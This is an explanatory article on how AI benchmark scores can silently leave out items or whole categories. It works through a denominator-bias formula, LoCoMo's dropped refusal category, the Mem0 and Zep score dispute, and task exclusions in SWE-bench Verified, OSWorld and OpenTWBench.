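# Benchmark scores that leave out whole categories, and how to audit which items are counted

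## How a benchmark score is computed and where items can drop out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. People usually cite its result as one number, the headline score, such as 73%. The score is the credit a model earned divided by the number of questions counted. This denominator is often smaller than the number of questions in the published benchmark, because single questions, and sometimes whole groups of them, drop out before the score is computed.

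### The basic terms

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists "sample" and "example" as synonyms in its glossary. Many benchmarks sort their items into categories, which are labelled groups that each test one ability. For example, LoCoMo, a test of conversational memory and the main case below, has a category of questions that the supplied material cannot answer, where the right response is to decline. The answer key holds the reference answer for each item. A grader, which may be a short program, a person or another language model, compares a model's response with the key and gives a verdict.

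The harness is the software that runs a model on the items, has the responses graded and computes the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 57 harnesses and sharply distinguishes them from benchmarks. A benchmark fixes the tasks, data, reference answers and metrics, while a harness carries out the measurement. Two teams can therefore run the same benchmark through different harnesses and compute their scores with different denominators.

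The scored set consists of the items whose results can change the headline score. Coverage is the share of published items that received a verdict, either overall or within one category.

### From the published dataset to the headline number

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a harness called Inspect. Inspect's tutorial includes a small dataset of computer-security questions. One item is the question "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?", and the answer key is "secure samesite and httponly". This item has to pass through five steps before it can affect a headline score, and it can be dropped from the count at any of them.

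The evaluator, the person or team running the benchmark, first **selects** which items to use. The evaluator may read the official procedure as not requiring an item's category (a protocol reading). A setting or line of code may keep some categories and drop others (a category filter). Someone may remove an item because they judge it faulty or find that it will not run. Or the evaluator may run only part of the benchmark, which can be good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises teams that adjust their prompts to do so on one portion of the items and report results on a separate portion, typically 20–30% of the total.

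During the run, the harness puts each question into a prompt and sends it to the model. A network fault, a crashed software environment or a missing file can stop an item from finishing. By default, Inspect aborts the whole evaluation at the first such error, which makes the failure obvious. If the evaluator sets it to continue instead, the failed item usually gets no score.

**Answered.** The model may name the right or wrong attributes, refuse, return nothing, or reply in a format the grader cannot read. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, a wrong, empty or badly formatted answer counts as zero and stays in the denominator. Not all scoring code does this. A script that loops over the stored answers instead of the published items skips any item that has no stored answer.

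**Graded.** Grading a multiple-choice response takes only a simple comparison. The cookie question can be answered in many ways, so Inspect has a second language model judge the response against the reference answer. This grader can fail even when the response is good, for instance by returning text from which the harness can't extract a verdict. Inspect then records the response as unscored and leaves it out of the average. An unusable reference answer raises an error, and if the run continues, that item is left out of the average too.

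UK AISI gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grader verdict. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, or one correct answer out of two scored. Dividing by all four items would give 0.25. The log lists two scored samples and one unscored sample but records the error in a separate field, so adding the two counts gives three items instead of four.

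Finally, the harness **aggregates** the verdicts into one number. If the model attempted each item several times, the harness first combines those attempts. Under Inspect's default, an item with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt receives full credit and does not appear in the unscored count. Where a grader gives several marks per item and one is missing, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* offers three options: stop with an error, skip the item, or count it as zero. The formula may include only certain categories or kinds of response, or may weight every category equally (a macro average) instead of every item (a micro average). The last step is to choose the headline result. Inspect uses the first metric of the first score unless the evaluator names another.

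Nobody has a good count of how often these steps go wrong. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 problems that users and developers reported about harnesses. In 8.3% of them, the code ran but produced incorrect results because of flaws in metrics, scoring or aggregation. Among problems at the assessment stage, where grading and averaging happen, the share was 25.9%. These figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. Dropped items are easier to miss than a crash because the score is still a plausible percentage, and the same study notes that infrastructure faults can appear as small shifts in a score.

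### What omission does to the score

The effect of leaving items out follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a benchmark has N published items, of which the harness counts K. The omitted share is w = (N − K) / N. Over the whole benchmark, the model's total credit is K times its average score on the counted items plus (N − K) times its average score on the omitted ones. Dividing by N gives:

**full score = (1 − w) × score on counted items + w × score on omitted items**

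Subtracting both sides from the score on counted items shows how far the published figure departs from the full one:

**score on counted items − full score = w × (score on counted items − score on omitted items)**

The distortion equals the share of items missing multiplied by the difference between the model's scores on the counted and missing items. Dropping half of a benchmark raises the score by one percentage point if the model does two points worse on the dropped half, while dropping only a tenth raises it by six points if the model does 60 points worse there. The same relation applies to surveys that some people do not answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that a high nonresponse rate can do little harm when those who answer resemble those who do not, and cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between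 nonresponse rates and bias. Low coverage of a benchmark is likewise a reason to look at what is missing, but it does not by itself give the size or direction of the error.

An invented example shows both directions. A benchmark for a library help desk has 200 items. The answers to 160 are in the handbook, and the right response to the other 40 is to say that the handbook has no answer. An evaluator leaves out those 40 items, so w = 0.2. System A answers nearly everything, whether or not the handbook has the answer. System B is cautious and sometimes declines questions that the handbook covers.

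| | Answerable items correct | Unanswerable items correct | Score with the 40 left out | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 136 of 160 (85%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 85% | 73% |
| System B | 112 of 160 (70%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 70% | 75% |

The omission raises System A's score by 12 points (0.2 × (85 − 25) = 12) and lowers System B's by 5 points (0.2 × (70 − 95) = −5). System A leads by 15 points on the counted items but trails by 2 on the full benchmark. Both systems were scored on the same items, so using the same scored set for every system does not prevent an omission from changing the ranking.

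The identity holds to two decimal places in a real case. Xiao and Cai (*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to particular cases. One of them, ConditionalQA, asks questions about policy documents, and its official scoring script skips any question that has no entry in the results file. Xiao and Cai gave three models the same 285 questions and required the answers in JSON, a structured text format. Haiku 5.5's results file had an entry for every question, GPT6 Luna's lacked 24 and Gemma 4 31B's lacked 53.

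The official script gave Luna 52.34% on 261 questions and Gemma 58.02% on 232. Counting each missing entry as zero lowered these scores to 47.93% and 47.23% on all 285. The identity gives the same figures when the omitted items score zero and w is 8.4% for Luna and 18.6% for Gemma. Gemma's lead of almost six points becomes a lead of less than one point for Luna, which is too little to rank the two.

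Xiao and Cai's correction uses fixed-denominator scoring, which divides by the full published item count and treats refusals, errors and missing responses as wrong. Under this rule, Luna and Gemma get zero on the questions where the answer format got in the way. Nobody measured how they would have scored on those questions otherwise, and a full score computed from fresh, readable answers could well be higher.

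The identity also holds when items can receive partial credit, as under ConditionalQA's metric, because it uses only the average score per item. But it requires every item to have equal weight.

### Omitted, impossible and miskeyed items

Two other defects leave the item in the denominator but are easy to mistake for omission, because they also make a score mean something different from what readers assume.

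An impossible item counts toward the score, but no response can earn credit for it. Xiao and Cai found four such items among the 96 test items in a tax task from LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tests. The task's scorer extracts a whole number p from the response and accepts it if |p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, where r is the reference amount. When the correct tax is zero, p would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11. No whole number does, so a model that correctly answers "zero" is marked wrong. The highest possible score is therefore 92 of 96, or 95.8%. When Xiao and Cai repaired the rule for zero, each of the three models gained four accepted answers.

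A miskeyed item is counted in the score and can earn credit, but its answer key is wrong. In the tax section of RuleArena, another of the nine benchmarks, the form tells the taxpayer to enter zero when a certain subtotal is negative, but the program that produced the answer key left this step out. In one item the subtotal is −$1,090, so the key records a refund of $387, when under the form's rule the taxpayer owes $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised the number of accepted answers from 209 to 224 for Haiku, from 241 to 261 for Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma. With a faulty key, a wrong answer can also earn credit. One Haiku response had matched the key only because its errors cancelled out, and it lost credit after the correction.

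Counting items reveals an omission but neither of these defects, since the counts are still 96 of 96 and 300 of 300. The distinction also matters because evaluators often deal with an impossible or miskeyed item by deleting it, which turns the defect into an omission. Such deletions can change scores noticeably. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks that an audit had flagged, the average model score rose on all five benchmarks checked. The higher score may be fairer, but it covers fewer items. Xiao and Cai therefore require anyone who rescores after excluding items to report both the original denominator and the retained one.

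### What "silently" means

An omission is silent when readers can't learn of it from the place where the score is quoted, such as a leaderboard row, a paper's abstract or a product page. It may still be recorded elsewhere, in a footnote, a configuration file or the published code. For example, if a score is quoted only as "85%", the omission is silent even if an appendix explains the exclusion in full. Quoting it as "85% (160 of 200 items; unanswerable questions excluded)" would disclose the omission.

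The word describes where the information is, not anyone's intent. Evaluators leave items out because a file is missing, a default setting skips them, or they followed advice to keep some items for tuning. Xiao and Cai write that ConditionalQA's script "silently removes the question from the denominator", though they could inspect the code that does this. They also rescored eight complete results files from an earlier study, and every score stayed the same because the flaw affects only files with missing entries.

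## How one memory benchmark lost its refusal questions

LoCoMo tests how well an AI system answers questions about a very long conversation. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). Language models wrote its dialogues between invented characters, and human annotators corrected them. The dialogues average about 600 turns, spread over as many as 32 sessions. Researchers and companies use LoCoMo to compare memory systems, which store facts from earlier conversations and pass the relevant ones to a language model when someone asks a question.

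The benchmark has five categories of question, but many published scores cover only four. The omitted category contains more than a fifth of the items.

### What the benchmark contains

The released question file covers ten dialogues and holds 1,986 questions. *H-Mem+* (2026), which introduces a memory system, gives the count for each category:

| Category number | Name | What a question asks for | Items | Share |
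|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | multi-hop | a conclusion from several parts of the conversation | 282 | 14.2% |
| 2 | temporal | a date, a duration or an order of events | 321 | 16.2% |
| 3 | open-domain | an answer that also needs general knowledge | 96 | 4.8% |
| 4 | single-hop | one stated fact | 841 | 42.3% |
| 5 | adversarial | something the conversation does not contain | 446 | 22.5% |

The names here follow the benchmark's code. Some papers pair names and numbers differently, which causes trouble of its own.

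Category 5 contains the questions that a system should decline to answer. For example, a question might ask for the name of a dog that neither speaker ever mentions.

The original evaluation scored both kinds of question by fixed rules. It scored answerable questions with F1, which measures word overlap by balancing how much of the response appears in the reference answer against how much of the reference answer appears in the response. It scored category 5 questions with a yes-or-no rule. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes this rule as giving 1 point if the model says "no information available". EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, the documentation for a public harness, lists the same combination.

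These questions were part of the benchmark's results from the start. Maharana and colleagues' project page lists adversarial questions as one of the five types and reports that models reading the whole conversation struggled with them, inventing answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which uses LoCoMo for a side experiment, says it follows the original paper's protocol and so covers all five categories.

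### From 1,986 questions to 1,540

The most influential shorter version came from Mem0, a company that makes a memory system. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared the company's system with six groups of alternatives on LoCoMo. They replaced F1 as the main measure with a language-model judge and averaged ten runs. They also dropped category 5, which left 1,540 questions in the other four categories (282 + 321 + 96 + 841).

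Their paper gives two reasons for excluding these questions. Ground truth answers "were unavailable", and the agent is expected to recognise the questions as unanswerable. The second reason undercuts the first, because a grader does not need a separate reference answer for each question if the right response to all of them is to decline. The paper discloses the exclusion in its dataset description, but its abstract mentions only "four question categories", so a reader who does not know that LoCoMo has five would not notice anything missing.

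Within weeks, Mem0's co-founder was describing this choice as a rule of the benchmark, writing in a May 2025 GitHub discussion that "the benchmark explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4" (quoted in Tanguturi, 2026, *ATANT v1.1*). The co-founder added that the score is the number of correct answers in those categories divided by the number of questions in them. Tanguturi treats the statement as support for the view that a correct reading of the protocol excludes category 5 from scoring. The support is weak because the statement comes from a competitor on the leaderboard and conflicts with the benchmark authors' own account, and because Mem0's paper had presented the exclusion as a decision about "our evaluation".

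The four-category reading is also built into software. *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) traces it to particular lines in two public runners, the scripts that carry out an evaluation. Mem0's runner sets `CATEGORIES_TO_EVALUATE` to `[1,2,3,4]`. The runner for EverMemOS, another memory system, contains `filter_category:[5]`. Both runners score the same questions, although the first setting lists the categories to keep and the second lists the one to drop. Anyone who runs either script with these settings gets a score out of 1,540 without deciding whether to include refusal questions.

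Later papers kept the exclusion and gave a variety of reasons for it:

- *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) cites missing reference answers.
- *SAGE* (2026) cites Chhikara and colleagues, among others, on the missing answers, and adds that the category tests declining to answer, whereas its own subject is how faithfully a system writes to memory.
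- *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares do not support adversarial questions.
- *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses the 1,540 questions "following prior work".
- *AMA* (2026), in its description of the dataset, lists four categories that add up to 1,540 and does not mention a fifth.

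By that last step the omission is hard to see, because the smaller number, 1,540, looks like the size of the benchmark. Even an audit of LoCoMo's quality used it. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) checked the answer key for 1,540 questions and referred to "all 1,540 original LoCoMo questions".

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Mem0 and Zep, which make competing memory systems, have argued publicly about the denominator. Mem0 offers its system as a managed platform and advertises a LoCoMo score of 91.6. Zep builds its published research into its product. Each has tested the other's product or disputed the other's numbers. Both have money at stake, so neither is a neutral source on which questions should count.

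In the 2025 Mem0 paper, Zep scored 65.99%, while the best version of Mem0 scored about 68%. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that the test had used its product incorrectly. It said Mem0's staff had given both speakers in each dialogue the role of the user, which could make the system treat them as one person, and had written the dates into the message text instead of the field intended for them. Zep claimed a score of 84%.

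The May 2025 GitHub discussion "Revisiting Zep's 84% LoCoMo Claim" challenged that number. Mem0's co-founder made the statement about categories 1–4 there. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page where the developers of a third memory system compare it with Mem0, cites the discussion for a recomputed score of 58.44%. Zep then changed the score in its post to 75.14%, plus or minus 0.17. Zep wrote in a correction notice that it "erred in how we calculated" the score, but did not describe the error.

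Zep may have counted correct answers from category 5 in the numerator while leaving the category's questions out of the denominator. The co-founder's formula restricts both to categories 1–4, which suggests that this was the complaint. A score of 58.44% corresponds to 900 correct answers out of 1,540, and a score of 84% to about 1,294. If the additional 394 came from category 5, Zep would have answered 88% of that category's 446 questions correctly. This is plausible, since Hebb Mind reports 88.3% for its own system.

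But the explanation also fits the other corrected score. At 75.14%, Zep would have had about 1,157 correct answers in the first four categories and needed another 137 from category 5, a success rate of 31%. Other systems have scored near that level as well. The suspected error is therefore possible but unproven, and the arithmetic can't show which correction was right. The calculation also assumes that the original and corrected scores describe the same responses, but Zep may have generated new ones.

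If this was the error, it differs from omitting a category because each correct refusal raises the score and no failed refusal lowers it. A perfect system would score 1,986 / 1,540, or 129%. Counted correctly, the responses in the first calculation would have scored 58.4% on the four categories or about 65% on all five, and either figure would have been defensible if labelled.

Zep says that both companies excluded category 5. If both scores cover only the first four categories, the 16.7-point difference between 58.44% and 75.14% must come from something else, such as how each side configured the product, prompted the model or graded the responses. The argument about the denominator was justified, but it covered only part of the disagreement.

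Mem0's advertised score of 91.6 is an ordinary case of leaving out questions without saying so. The company describes the score as "on LoCoMo" in a sentence that does not give the number of questions, and Hebb Mind lists it as a result for categories 1–4.

### Whether the refusal questions can be scored

Zep calls category 5 "unusable" because it lacks reference answers, and says this forced both companies to leave it out. Tanguturi went through the file and found that 444 of the 446 questions do have an empty answer key. The other two have yes-or-no answers.

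He also found that the matching function in a runner in Mem0's code marks a response wrong if either the response or the reference answer is empty. The 444 questions with empty reference answers, 22.4% of the benchmark, are therefore impossible to get right when scored with this function. A system gets zero on them whether it correctly declines to answer or makes something up.

This is a defect in one piece of code, and Tanguturi proposes a five-line repair that credits a refusal, and not an invented answer, when the key is empty. But he goes too far in concluding that published adversarial scores only measure a function that cannot score the category. That function could credit at most two of the 446 questions, or 0.4%. Published scores for category 5 run from under 1% to nearly 90%, so most of them must come from other scoring code.

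Tanguturi has a competing interest too. He works for Kenotic Labs, which has its own memory system, and he wrote ATANT, a benchmark he recommends in place of LoCoMo for measuring what he calls continuity. The system scores 96% on ATANT. On three of LoCoMo's ten dialogues, it got 42 of 476 questions right (8.8%), which he describes as a lower bound because of the matching defect. This is a reason for caution about his broader case that LoCoMo measures the wrong thing, but it doesn't affect his finding about the code, which anyone can check.

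Several teams have scored the category with no repair to Mem0's runner:

- Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *CoMem*, accept a response if it is empty or matches a refusal rule.
- *H-Mem+* reports the number of correct refusals out of 446 for each of eight systems, next to a separate score for the 1,540 answerable questions.
- Chen and colleagues kept to four categories for their main comparison, then had a language model grade all 446 questions with a strict prompt about whether the system recognised that it could not answer.

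These efforts answer the objection that the category has no usable key, but they do not show that a category 5 score is precise. A rule that matches certain phrases can mark a good refusal as wrong. *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026) reports that, on a single dialogue with 199 questions, the system's category 5 score rose from 0.447 to 1.000 once its refusals used wording the scorer accepts. The wording accounts for at least much of that gain, and it could distort comparisons between systems in the same way. *MutMem* (2026) reports 68.83% on the category with a language-model judge and 84.30 with the benchmark's own scorer.

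*The Sleeping Agent*, which studies methods that shorten a conversation before storing it, raises a more serious objection, that category 5 rewards memory loss. If a method discards too much, the model will have little information to answer from and will more often say it has none, which earns points on category 5. H-Mem, one of the eight systems in the *H-Mem+* comparison, fits this pattern. It correctly declined 396 of the 446 adversarial questions, more than any other system, but its F1 on the answerable questions was 0.10, the lowest of the eight.

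That is a good reason not to quote a refusal rate alone, but a weaker reason to drop the category from the total, because the answerable questions already penalise a system for declining too much. A program that refused every question would score 22.5% on all 1,986 items under the original rule. The four-category score penalises a system for refusing answerable questions but never for answering unanswerable ones, so it favours systems that always guess.

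Sources also disagree about whether the category 5 questions are unanswerable. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) says that they are answerable and that their reference answers are ordinary phrases, such as "self-care is important". This contradicts Maharana and colleagues' description of the category and Tanguturi's count of empty keys. Tanguturi quotes the same phrase as a reference answer from category 4. The phrase is probably the correct answer to a category 4 question and a tempting wrong answer to a similar question in category 5. If so, an evaluator who treats it as the reference answer in category 5 rewards the mistake that the category is supposed to catch.

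The paper's own system does badly on the category, but the paper still reports totals with and without it, "because a category is not excludable on the grounds that we lose it".

The categories that evaluators keep also contain errors. penfieldlabs found 99 in the answer key for those 1,540 questions, or 6.4%, including 24 questions that attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. The auditors also wrote deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to every question, and the language-model judge used in published evaluations accepted 62.81% of them. There is no matching error count for category 5, where an error would be a question that the conversation does answer, so the evidence doesn't show that the discarded category is worse than the rest. An evaluator can reasonably leave category 5 out when studying something narrower, as *SAGE* does, but the score then covers only LoCoMo's answerable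 questions.

### What leaving them out does to the score

The effect is easiest to see in the results that Liu and colleagues published for CoMem, a method that saves a language model's partly processed version of a document so that the model does less work for each new question. They had GPT-4o judge the 1,540 answerable questions and applied the refusal rule to the other 446. They give percentages for each category, from which the number of correct responses follows:

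| Category | Correct | Items | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 282 | 26.95% |
| 2 | 61 | 321 | 19.00% |
| 3 | 29 | 96 | 30.21% |
| 4 | 583 | 841 | 69.32% |
| **Categories 1–4** | **749** | **1,540** | **48.64%** |
| 5 | 11 | 446 | 2.47% |
| **All categories** | **760** | **1,986** | **38.27%** |

CoMem correctly declined only 11 of the 446 questions in category 5, so dropping that category raises its score by 10.4 points. The omitted-share formula gives the same result because 22.5% of the items are missing and the system scores 46.2 points lower on them than on the rest. Liu and colleagues report both totals and treat the lower one as the main result.

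Leaving out category 5, by contrast, lowers Hebb Mind's score by 3.2 points, from 77.0% to 73.8%, because the system got 88.3% of that category's adversarial questions right. The developers acknowledge that their strongest category had "propped up" the overall figure, and they use 73.8% when comparing their system with Mem0.

Other systems fall between and beyond these two. In the table below, the full scores for MemForest and EverMemOS are approximate because they combine separate results on the two groups of questions, and those results used different grading prompts.

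| System | Categories 1–4 | Category 5 | All 1,986 items | Change when category 5 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 84.1% | 19.7% | about 69.6% | +14.5 points |
| MemForest | 84.1% | 35.9% | about 73.3% | +10.8 points |
| CoMem | 48.6% | 2.5% | 38.3% | +10.4 points |
| MutMem | 75.6% | 68.8% | 74.1% | +1.5 points |
| Hebb Mind | 73.8% | 88.3% | 77.0% | −3.2 points |

The rows come from different teams, models and judges, so readers can't use the table to rank all five systems. The first two rows are comparable because Chen and colleagues tested MemForest and EverMemOS with the same language model. These two systems tie at 84.1% on the four usual categories. On category 5, MemForest got 160 questions right and EverMemOS got 88, which puts MemForest ahead by 3.6 points on the full benchmark. Chen and colleagues built MemForest, but they kept the tie as their main result even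 though the full count favours their system.

Leaving out the refusal questions can also change how systems rank. In the *H-Mem+* comparison, a system called ReadAgent has an average F1 of 0.390 on the answerable questions, slightly ahead of the 0.379 for a baseline taken from the original LoCoMo paper. But the baseline correctly declined 357 of the adversarial questions, while ReadAgent declined only 216. If each correct refusal earns one point and scores are averaged over all 1,986 items, as under the original scoring rule, the baseline scores 0.474 and ReadAgent 0.411. ReadAgent drops from third to fifth among the eight systems.

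That doesn't happen in every comparison. The six methods for which Liu and colleagues report both totals keep the same order with or without category 5, because all of them do poorly on it, with success rates between 0.4% and 7.6%. An evaluator can't know whether the category would change the order without scoring it.

### Category names that do not match their numbers

The question file identifies categories only by number, and evaluators have attached the names differently. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* compared the order in which the LoCoMo paper describes the categories with the numbers in the released code and found that only the fifth agrees. *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) arrived at the code's arrangement independently, by matching the number of questions in each category. The item counts also reveal which names two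 later papers used:

| Number | Items | Order in the LoCoMo paper | Released code | *MutMem* | *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | single-hop | multi-hop | single-hop | single-hop |
| 2 | 321 | multi-hop | temporal | temporal | temporal |
| 3 | 96 | temporal | open-domain | open-domain | multi-hop |
| 4 | 841 | open-domain | single-hop | multi-hop | open-domain |
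| 5 | 446 | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |

*MutMem*'s reported rates of 48.94% for "single-hop" and 88.11% for "multi-hop" correspond exactly to 138 of 282 and 741 of 841 questions. Together with the correct answers in the other three categories, these add up to its published total of 1,472 correct answers.

Comparing categories by name can then be badly misleading, because Hebb Mind and MutMem use "multi-hop" for different sets of questions. Hebb Mind's multi-hop score, 72.0% with Mem0's grading prompt, covers the 282 questions in category 1, where MutMem scored 48.94%. MutMem's multi-hop score of 88.11% covers the 841 questions in category 4, where Hebb Mind scored 86.9%. Comparing the two multi-hop scores puts MutMem 16 points ahead. Matching the categories by number puts it 23 points behind on category 1 and about one point ahead on category 4, although different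 judges graded the two systems.

The common filter avoids this confusion because category 5 is adversarial in every version. Any other category name would be ambiguous. For example, "open-domain questions excluded" could mean that 96 items (5% of the benchmark) are missing or that 841 (42%) are. Giving the category number and the item count removes the ambiguity.

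## Tasks removed before the run: broken environments, missing images and faulty questions

Leaving out LoCoMo's category 5 removes every item with that label. Evaluators also remove individual tasks from across a benchmark because a task's software will not run, a question depends on an image the model never receives, or someone has judged the question faulty. These removals are often justified, but they can still change the score, especially when the removed tasks are faulty.

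### Tasks that will not run

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks consists of a code repository from one of 12 open-source Python projects and a description of a reported problem. The model edits the code, and the harness runs tests that the model has not seen. These tests require old versions of many software packages to run together, and on some evaluators' machines a few tasks fail whatever the model does.

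Several evaluators have dealt with this by leaving those tasks out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which this research organisation documents its own runs, gives three different counts:

| Evaluation | Tasks scored | Tasks left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6% |

In each case, the team running the model chose which tasks to remove. The GPT-5 and Claude scores share between 466 and 477 tasks, but those tasks can't be identified from the counts alone.

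Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems, typically because their tests need network access or their repository versions conflict with the packages the task specifies. Epoch AI blocks network access during runs to prevent cheating, so this rule probably explains some of the exclusions, and an evaluator with different rules would exclude different tasks.

Epoch AI tested the effect of the exclusion by taking GPT-5 Mini's result from a leaderboard run by SWE-bench's developers and recomputing it without the 16 tasks. It reports 59.9% for all 500 tasks and 59.8% for the remaining 484. These figures are probably swapped, because no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 59.9%, whereas 299 of 500 is 59.8% and 290 of 484 is 59.9%. The difference is 0.1 points either way. If the figures are swapped, the model solved nine of the 16 excluded tasks, and the score changed little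 because that is close to its rate on the rest.

The exclusion could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all 484 remaining tasks and would have failed all 16 excluded ones. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect in practice, because 11 of the 16 had already been solved by at least one model on an earlier version of the same leaderboard.

That is reasonable, but one model scoring near 60% is weak evidence about models near the top. A model that solves 95% of the 484 tasks and half of the other 16 gains 1.4 points (0.032 × 45) when the 16 are left out. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated in September 2026, 0.8 points separate first place from third.

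Evaluators can also repair a task instead of dropping it. For later models, Anthropic fixed the failing tasks and ran all 500, and Epoch AI kept one task by amending its list of tests. Repairing a task keeps it in the denominator, but it is no longer identical to the published one.

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Eight of its 369 tasks involve Google Drive, and Google's login checks can stop them from starting even when the evaluator has configured everything correctly. According to the benchmark's project page (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWorld*, 2024), evaluators may therefore report results on either all 369 tasks or the other 361, but should state which they used. Epoch AI notes in its review of the benchmark that most evaluations leave out the eight tasks.

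The rule is public, but it lets an evaluator decide whether to count the Drive tasks after seeing the results. Suppose an agent solves 240 of the 361 ordinary tasks. If the evaluator attempts the eight Drive tasks and all of them fail at login, the score is 240 of 369, or 65.0%. If the evaluator skips them, the same agent scores 240 of 361, or 66.5%.

According to OSWorld's documentation, the results script computes success rates from only the tasks that were attempted. The eight permitted exclusions therefore drop out of the denominator without any extra setting, but so would any other missing task. If a run stopped early with 40 tasks unattempted, the script would divide by 40 fewer, and readers could detect this only from the task count.

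Two scores that cover the same number of tasks may not be based on identical tasks. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's developers had changed most of the task instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% since then, so scores on "361 tasks" from different months may come from noticeably different tests.

### Questions that need a missing image

In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a large test from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations. They extracted four-option questions as text from the official PDF files, which lost the figures. A model can't work out the answer to a question that depends on a missing figure, but a random guess is still right a quarter of the time.

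The team first wrote a filter to remove questions with phrases that point to a figure. They couldn't just search for the Chinese character for "figure", because the word for "books" contains the same character and the search would also have deleted library-science questions. The filter removed 6,113 items before publication, and the team thought that had solved the problem.

After the first release, the team looked at subjects with low scores and found questions the filter had missed. One was to name the muscle marked with an asterisk in the figure, a wording the filter did not recognise. The team then reviewed all 148 subjects and withdrew 2,180 more questions from 97 of them. About 86% of the withdrawn questions referred to a figure. The others continued an earlier question or needed a missing table, passage or attachment.

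Only the second removal makes the scored set differ from the published set, because the 6,113 items never entered the published benchmark. The published dataset contains 255,854 questions, including the 2,180 excluded from scoring. Huang and colleagues compute every score on the remaining 253,674, or 99.1% of the dataset.

Withdrawing questions at that level barely changes the headline score. A model that scores 80% on the usable questions and guesses on the withdrawn ones gains about half a point when they are removed. The effect on single subjects can be much larger, because the withdrawn questions are concentrated in subjects that rely on pictures. Dentistry lost 277, electronics 166 and diagnostic radiology 142, so three of the 148 subjects account for 27% of the withdrawals. Huang and colleagues say this concentration is why the problem had not shown up in the overall scores.

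They also explain why their first check failed. Wrongly deleted questions are easy to find by reading through the deleted items, but faulty questions that the filter missed look like the rest of the benchmark, so the only way to count them is to read the questions that remain. They report that the first filter had missed nearly a quarter of the questions that refer to a figure.

Some evaluators drop image questions because the model they are testing cannot process images, even though nothing is wrong with the questions. The score then covers only the text questions, so the model should be compared with models that can process images on those questions alone.

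### Questions judged faulty

Deciding that a question is faulty takes more judgement than noticing that it will not run. SWE-bench Verified was made through such decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A task was excluded if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem.

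The screening excluded 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then kept as many of the longest remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

A score could double because the developers removed impossible tasks, or merely because they removed hard ones. OpenAI compared scores on tasks with similar estimated working times. If the new set only contained a larger share of easy tasks, scores within each difficulty level would have stayed the same. They rose, which supports the explanation that impossible tasks had been removed. The evidence is strongest for the two easiest levels, which contain most of the tasks, and weaker for long tasks, since fewer than 10% of tasks in the new set would take a developer more than an hour.

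The new set also has its own name, SWE-bench Verified, which makes it clear that its scores don't cover the full original benchmark. In most later cases where tasks were removed, the benchmark kept its old name.

#### How the threshold changes the result

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* uses a language-model agent to look for faults in benchmark tasks. The agent reads a task's instructions, files and tests, and in one mode also the records of earlier attempts. The agent rates a problem that makes the task unsolvable as major, and one that someone with enough expertise could get around as minor. Removing every task with either kind of problem raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

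The choice between the two thresholds matters a great deal. These are three entries from the recomputed SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where each entry is a coding agent built on one or more language models:

| Entry | Public score and rank | Major problems removed | Major and minor problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2%, 1st | 84.1%, 1st | 90.8%, 1st |
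| EPAM AI/Run Developer Agent | 76.8%, 5th | 81.3%, 7th | 87.5%, 13th |
| Warp | 75.6%, 11th | 79.7%, 15th | 88.3%, 4th |

Warp falls four places under one rule and rises seven under the other, so anyone who chose the threshold after seeing this table could argue for either result.

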